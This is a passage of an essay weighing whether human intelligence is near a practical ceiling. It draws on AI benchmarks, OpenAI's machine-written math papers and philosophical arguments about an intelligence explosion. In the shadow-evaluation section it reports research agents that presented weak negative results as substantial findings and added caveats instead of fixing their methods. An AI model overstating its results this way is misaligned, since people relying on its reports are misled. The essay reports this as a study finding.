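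The experiments do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor thought human performance at persuasion was close to the limit, yet elite debaters achieved less than two thirds of the AI's effect. They might answer that a minor human limitation, such as limited patience, caused the gap, since they concede that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for such things. But this limitation made a large difference, at least at first, when the AI's effect was 12.9 points and the humans' was 7.3. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the effects had shrunk to 1.9 and 0.4 points.

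### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematical problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. Scores rose several-fold within a year. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer distinguish them.

A system that can barely solve every problem on a benchmark gets the same perfect score as one that could solve problems ten times as hard. The rise in Tier 4 scores shows rapid progress on problems of that difficulty, but it doesn't measure ability on harder ones. Narayanan and Kapoor compare benchmarks to false summits, which look like the top of the mountain until a climber reaches them. They use the comparison to warn against exaggerating progress, but it also means that a perfect score is no evidence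 that the machine has reached a limit.

Unsolved problems don't have this defect, because nobody has set a maximum score. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s.

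Mathematicians had checked little of the work in the 722 manuscripts when OpenAI released them, and an independent group that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers for errors in less than 24 hours. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and OpenAI also revised 14 others. Those 17 papers are about 2 percent of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because reviewers had barely started.

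OpenAI also released versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the ones before. This makes a hidden mistake in the logic very unlikely. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, and judge whether the result matters. A month earlier, OpenAI had claimed that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. It said the model found the solution in 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

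If even a few of the most famous results hold up, a machine will have solved problems that generations of mathematicians could not, and human ability will not be the ceiling in mathematics. The size of the machine's lead would still be hard to measure, because some open problems have defeated many brilliant people while others have hardly been worked on. A list of solved problems also can't show how many harder ones the machine could solve.

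### Where agents still fall short

Computers can often check proofs, but much research can't be checked this way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on such research using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an AI agent. Because the papers weren't public, the agent couldn't look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the language model, web access and more computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

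The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to those in the original papers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their credit. They asked other AI systems to review drafts, and these systems found many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

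Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but regard the papers as unambiguously poor. A repeat of one test with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures. (Kapoor and Narayanan are both co-authors, so the people who ran the test include two who had publicly doubted that machines would far surpass people.)

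These failures limit what we can conclude from the successes. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most persuasive model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, but its close successor could not produce an acceptable paper. However, we cannot infer how far the limit is above human ability from a machine that does worse than people. A chess program from 1980 lost to grandmasters, and its games could not have shown how far above grandmasters the limit was.

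### From single tasks to general intelligence

In chess and Go, machines reached human level and then went far past it, more or less without slowing down. Forecasting bots haven't done this yet, and have stayed close to the professionals for two tournaments. At noughts and crosses, a machine can't do better than a competent person. Some people argue that machines have gone far past human level at every measurable task where they have reached it, so human level can't be anything special. They would need a reason to expect the pattern seen in chess and Go to hold for other tasks.

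The choice of tasks also biases the record. Researchers can only report that a machine has passed people where they have a way to keep score, and the same scores make it easier to train machines. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because the rules of Go determine who has won. Lean can check whether a program's proof is correct. Forecasting companies can have their bots predict past events from older data as often as they like. Research programmes and business strategies take longer to score, so they are under-represented among the tasks where machines have passed people, and machines may improve at them more slowly.

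Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing AI with unaided humans. They argue that people have always increased their abilities with tools, so AI should be compared with a person who has the help of AI. By that standard machines may never be far ahead. But changing the standard doesn't change how far performance can rise above the level of unaided humans. They accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. A person who does so plays as well as the machine, far above any unaided human.

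When a machine beats the best humans at a task, as in chess and Go, it shows that human ability is not the upper limit for that task. The machine's lead can't be converted into a figure for general intelligence. AlphaGo couldn't hold a conversation, and its lead over Lee Sedol doesn't indicate how much better than a human a machine could be at running a hospital. Today's language models cover a far wider range of tasks, but they learned much of what they know from human writing, so Ord's point about missing training data applies to them. A model that learns to imitate experts may run out of examples near the experts' level, unless it can practise on its own and find out whether it was right. It can play a game of Go and learn the result in seconds, whereas a drug trial takes years.

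## Who bears the burden of proof

Nobody has measured how far the most intelligent humans are from the practical upper limit, so the two sides often argue about who should have to provide evidence. Some ask those who expect far more intelligent minds to show that such minds are possible, while others ask the doubters to say what would prevent such minds from existing.

The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has this burden, and if it fails to prove guilt, the court acquits the defendant, but the acquittal doesn't prove innocence. In a dispute about facts, the burden falls on whoever makes a claim. People who decline to accept the claim don't have to prove it false, but if they assert the opposite, they need evidence too.

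### Could humans be the limit?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly lists five assumptions behind the idea that superhuman AI will soon take over, and writes that none of them is based on evidence. One is that intelligence can expand without limit. He argues that other physical quantities, such as temperature and speed, are finite, and that intelligence is probably finite too.

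Anyone who asserts the strong claim does have to support it, so this is a fair demand. But Kelly's own argument supports only a ceiling at some unknown distance. The speed of light is finite, and it is about 30 million times as fast as a sprinter. (He also says that space is finite, which cosmologists don't know.)

Kelly then asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" Even if nobody could answer him, the near-ceiling view would still need evidence of its own. His essay also partly answers the question. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and points out that squirrels can remember for years where they hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do. So humans are not at the limit for that kind of memory.

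Kelly considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless because no single scale combines all these abilities. If he is right, saying that humans have reached the maximum is just as meaningless. He could still claim that humans are at the limit of a particular ability, but he would have to say which one and give evidence for the claim.

### Walsh and Yampolskiy

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh takes neither side on whether the limit of intelligence is far beyond us, but he sets a high standard for the claim that it is. He sees little reason why the limit should "necessarily" be far beyond us, but it could very probably be that far away without necessarily being so. He favours the weak claim, having predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that they would then improve themselves at a runaway, exponential rate.

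In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied to each of Walsh's arguments. He had published much the same objections to runaway growth a year before Walsh, but he considers such growth more likely than Walsh does. He agrees that intelligence has limits but suggests that they may be too high for machines to reach in practice. He speculates that the physical constants behind those limits might change over time, though nobody has established that they do. He calls it an open question whether a self-improving machine would reach a limit. His reply therefore shows that Walsh's limits need not prevent an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't rule out that they would.

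They also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh imagines a machine that improves itself for ever, with each gain half the size of the last. If it starts at 1, it reaches 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and never gets past 2. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can also add up without limit. His example is the harmonic series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …

This sum eventually exceeds any number, but very slowly. A machine that started at 1 and made gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would need more than 12,000 improvements to reach 10, and about 272 million to reach 20. At one improvement a day, it would reach 10 after 34 years and 20 after about 746,000 years. After a century it would be only a little above 11, so a forecaster interested in the next century could treat that level as a ceiling. Yampolskiy's example therefore doesn't support the strong claim.

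Yampolskiy also questions Vinge's example of the dog whose mind runs very fast. Animals have learned some sign language and basic arithmetic, so he thinks a dog with thousands of years of training might play decent chess. Until someone can test this on an accurate digital dog, he regards the argument against speed as speculation. His own suggestion is also untested, so neither he nor Walsh can use the dog to show how much intelligence extra speed would bring.

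### What each position has to show

The weak claim has the lightest burden of proof, because it is true if even one mind more intelligent than any human is possible. Vinge's fast but otherwise ordinary mind would probably qualify. The middle claim needs evidence about returns above human level, which is much harder to get.

The strong claim covers every forecast and plan, so its supporters would have to show that no ceiling is near enough to affect any of them. The near-ceiling view is just as sweeping, since it implies that no obtainable combination of hardware and methods would produce a mind much more intelligent than the ablest humans. A list of failed designs can't establish this, because somebody might still find one that works. Supporters of this view need to show that an obstacle exists that applies even to materials and methods nobody has tried.

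The near-ceiling view and the middle claim can also both be false. If the ceiling were moderately above human level, it would be neither near nor distant. Finding a flaw in the case for either a near or a distant ceiling therefore does not establish the other.

Someone who suspends judgement about where the ceiling is has nothing to prove. But it is easy to slip from "I don't know" to "nobody could ever know", which is a claim about what evidence is possible, or to "a near ceiling and a distant one are equally likely", which gives each possibility a definite probability.

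*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a LessWrong post from the early 2010s, compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reaches further, but the remaining discoveries may also be further apart, so each increase in brightness might reveal less than the one before. The post concludes that nobody knows whether intelligence quickly hits diminishing returns. That is reasonable, and it means that supporters of an intelligence explosion can't just assume high returns. But the post also says the probability of an explosion is unlikely to be much above 1 percent. Such a low figure needs evidence that discoveries are too far apart for brighter searchlights to keep up.

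The post also asks why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. A reader later replied that one had since done so. The earlier lack of such a program was only weak evidence against self-taught machines, because few people then had the hardware or methods to build one.

### The principle of mediocrity

In the 2007 blog post *Science as Attire*, Yudkowsky puts the burden of proof on people who accept that AI might become mildly more intelligent than humans but dismiss strongly superhuman AI as pseudoscience. He says they have no theory from which to calculate an upper limit and know of no law that forbids such a machine. He thinks they object because the idea reminds them of apocalyptic literature.

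No known law of physics forbids far more intelligent minds, so they may be possible, and that is a good reason not to call the idea pseudoscience. But it doesn't show that they are probable, because many things that physics allows never happen. Walsh quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who lists jet-pack commuting and mile-high buildings among the futuristic fantasies of his childhood.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post wondered whether people who expect a singularity had a bias of their own. Yudkowsky conceded that without a specific theory of how thinking works, nobody can disprove a "magical upper bound" just above human intelligence. But he saw reasons to doubt such a bound. Evolution doesn't build optimal systems, and human reasoning has many known flaws. He also appealed to the principle of mediocrity, the presumption that our position on a scale is not special unless we have reason to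 think it is.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considers limits on how intelligent a system can be as one obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He accepts that physics and the principles of computation may impose such limits, but sees little reason to think that human thought is near them. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had just recently brought a species close to them.

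### Putting numbers on mediocrity

A simple calculation shows how much this argument can prove. Suppose that intelligence has a scale on which "twice as intelligent" makes sense, and that the ceiling is somewhere between human level and R orders of magnitude above it. Suppose also that the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A ceiling between one and two times human level is then as likely as one between two and four times, or between 100 and 200 times, as long as these all fall within the range. The chance that the ceiling is within a factor of two of human level is

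log₁₀(2) / R ≈ 0.301 / R

The table gives the result for three ranges, along with the chance that the ceiling is within 1 percent of human level.

| Highest ceiling considered possible | Chance it is within 1 percent of us | Chance it is within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude up (about 3 times human level) | 0.9% | 60% |
| Three orders up (1,000 times) | 0.14% | 10% |
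| Ten orders up (10 billion times) | 0.04% | 3% |

For all three ranges, a ceiling almost exactly at human level is very unlikely. Mediocrity is therefore a good argument against Yudkowsky's "magical upper bound", as long as nothing ties the ceiling to our level. But people who hold the near-ceiling view could claim only that the ceiling is within a factor of two of human level, and the chance that they are right would then vary from 3 to 60 percent, depending on the range. Mediocrity doesn't determine the range, and the two sides disagree mostly about which one to choose.

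Averaging the three ranges still requires choosing how likely each one is. If they are equally likely to be correct, the chance of a ceiling within a factor of two is about 24 percent. The narrowest range contributes 20 of those 24 percentage points, so the result mostly reflects the probability given to that range at the start. Including every ceiling up to infinity doesn't work either, because an even spread over an endless range would make the chance of a ceiling below any particular level zero. The strong claim would then follow from the choice of range, without any evidence.

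The answer also depends on the scale used. If the probability is spread evenly on a linear scale from 1 to 1,000 times human level, the stretch from 1 to 2 is one part in 999, so the chance that the ceiling is within a factor of two of human level falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent.

All these calculations assume a scale of intelligence that nobody has. IQ can't serve as one, because someone with an IQ of 200 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. Even in chess, as Hutter showed, one player can look slightly better or many times better than another, depending on the scale.

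### When being near the top is no coincidence

Chalmers would be surprised to find humans near the practical limit of intelligence, because that limit and the human level seem to have different causes. Physics and engineering set the limit, while selection for reproduction set the human level. But if selection had kept raising intelligence until it reached the limit, it would be no coincidence that we are near it. In the toy model of selection, this happens when extra intelligence reduces fitness only slightly.

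Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that human intelligence stopped rising because it reached the ceiling, and that otherwise the probability is spread evenly over three orders of magnitude. The chance that the ceiling is within a factor of two of human intelligence is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 percent, rather than 10 percent. An argument from mediocrity therefore also needs evidence about why selection stopped raising intelligence. The limits imposed by food and childbirth provide some of that evidence, because they could have stopped the rise well below the ceiling, which makes the ceiling itself a less likely cause.

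Walsh uses the same principle to argue against a different claim. He says Copernicus and Darwin taught us that we are not as special as we would like to believe, and infers that human intelligence is probably not a tipping point beyond which machines will improve explosively. Yudkowsky uses mediocrity to deny that progress ends exactly at our level. The two arguments are compatible, and neither shows what happens at higher levels of intelligence.

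People can also reject mediocrity by giving a reason why humans are special, and Yampolskiy suggests one. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and memory could compute exactly what a general-purpose computer can, so human-level intelligence may be an important threshold. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* similarly argues that human reasoning with mathematical models is in principle fully general. Like Deutsch's claim about universal explainers, these arguments allow for minds with far more speed and memory than ours.

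### Thorstad's demand for strong evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) objects to a more specific prediction, that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He calls this extraordinary and says it needs extraordinary evidence. In his view, it isn't enough for supporters to show that such growth is physically possible or that nothing rules it out. He thinks people should consider it very unlikely until supporters provide many excellent reasons to expect it.

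Part of his reason is that rapid growth often slows. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations expected the number to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. So even a long record of accelerating growth is poor evidence that the acceleration will continue.

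Thorstad also describes obstacles to self-improvement. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Any slow step can also hold up the rest. If engineers made nine tenths of a program's work instantaneous but could not speed up the remaining tenth, the program would run only ten times faster.

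He mainly disputes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the machines are about 1,000 times as intelligent as the first after 73 generations. But if each percentage gain is only nine tenths of the previous one (10 percent, 9 percent, 8.1 percent and so on), the machines never become even 2.7 times as intelligent as the first. A small departure from proportionality can therefore prevent an intelligence explosion.

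Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. He suggests that Turing was only fairly slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy improvements were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers, so the example is about design ability rather than intelligence. Both criticisms are convincing. The thesis has to hold through many generations of machines, and Turing's success is evidence about only one step.

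### How far Thorstad's argument reaches

Slow growth could still take machines far above human level, so the middle claim could be true without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew at 2 percent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. He gives these figures to show that even exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion. His case is mainly about speed. Only his discussion of physical constraints directly concerns where the ceiling is, and he doesn't argue that it is near human level.

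Diminishing returns to research don't have to stop progress either. Thorstad notes that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Yet the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, because companies put far more labour and money into research. Machines that could do research might add much more labour still. Thorstad answers that the remaining problems would be harder for humans and machines alike. That is true, but progress depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty, and nobody has measured how fast the difficulty rises once machines pass human level.

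Another of Thorstad's arguments depends on the choice of scale. He says that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, and cites Elo ratings in chess and Go. But a linear rise in Elo means exponential growth in playing strength. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that has grown exponentially. They could name playing strength in chess, but would still have to explain why it is a better measure of intelligence than Elo. This reply doesn't apply to weather prediction, another of his examples.

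His recommendation of very low credence needs support, unlike a refusal to judge. The support comes partly from how specific the prediction of explosive growth is. Growth has to start, stay fast and continue through many generations, and the prediction fails if any one of these doesn't happen. The middle claim, that the practical ceiling is far above human level, has fewer conditions, so someone can reasonably give explosive growth a low probability and this claim a much higher one.

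### Proof and precaution

Choosing what to do can require less evidence than winning an argument. Buying a smoke alarm makes sense without proof that the house will burn down, because a fire is a serious possibility, the loss would be great and the alarm is cheap.

A precaution that costs C and reduces the probability of a loss L by d is worth taking when d × L is greater than C. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that machines far more intelligent than humans will cause a loss of 1,000 units, and that a precaution costing 10 units would halve that chance. The precaution prevents an average loss of 0.025 × 1,000, or 25 units, so it is worth taking. If the chance were 1 percent, it would prevent an average loss of only 5 units, less than it costs. The break-even point is 2 percent, so a planner would only have to judge whether the risk is above that, which is far easier than proving that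 the machines will exist.

A low probability is therefore not enough to make a risk a low priority, as the LessWrong post's argument suggests. Even at 1 percent, the precaution would be worth taking if it meant giving up 4 units instead of 10. The size of the loss and whether the precaution would work also matter.

This reasoning can be abused, because anyone could demand money by inventing a large enough disaster. Before people spend much on a possibility, it should have some support beyond the fact that nobody has disproved it. Machines that have passed the best humans at particular tasks provide some. Precautions also use money that could do good elsewhere. Thorstad argues that belief in an intelligence explosion helped to shift charitable giving away from global health and towards preventing disasters from self-improving AI. Donors need to compare what their money is likely to achieve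 in each cause.

Which side needs stronger evidence depends on the decision. A government that dropped its safeguards because it believed humans were near the upper limit of intelligence would need good evidence for that belief, since a mistake could do great harm. A health service that stopped funding cancer research because it expected machines to find the cures within ten years would need good evidence that such machines were possible and would arrive in time. If it was wrong, patients would die for lack of treatments that human researchers could have developed.
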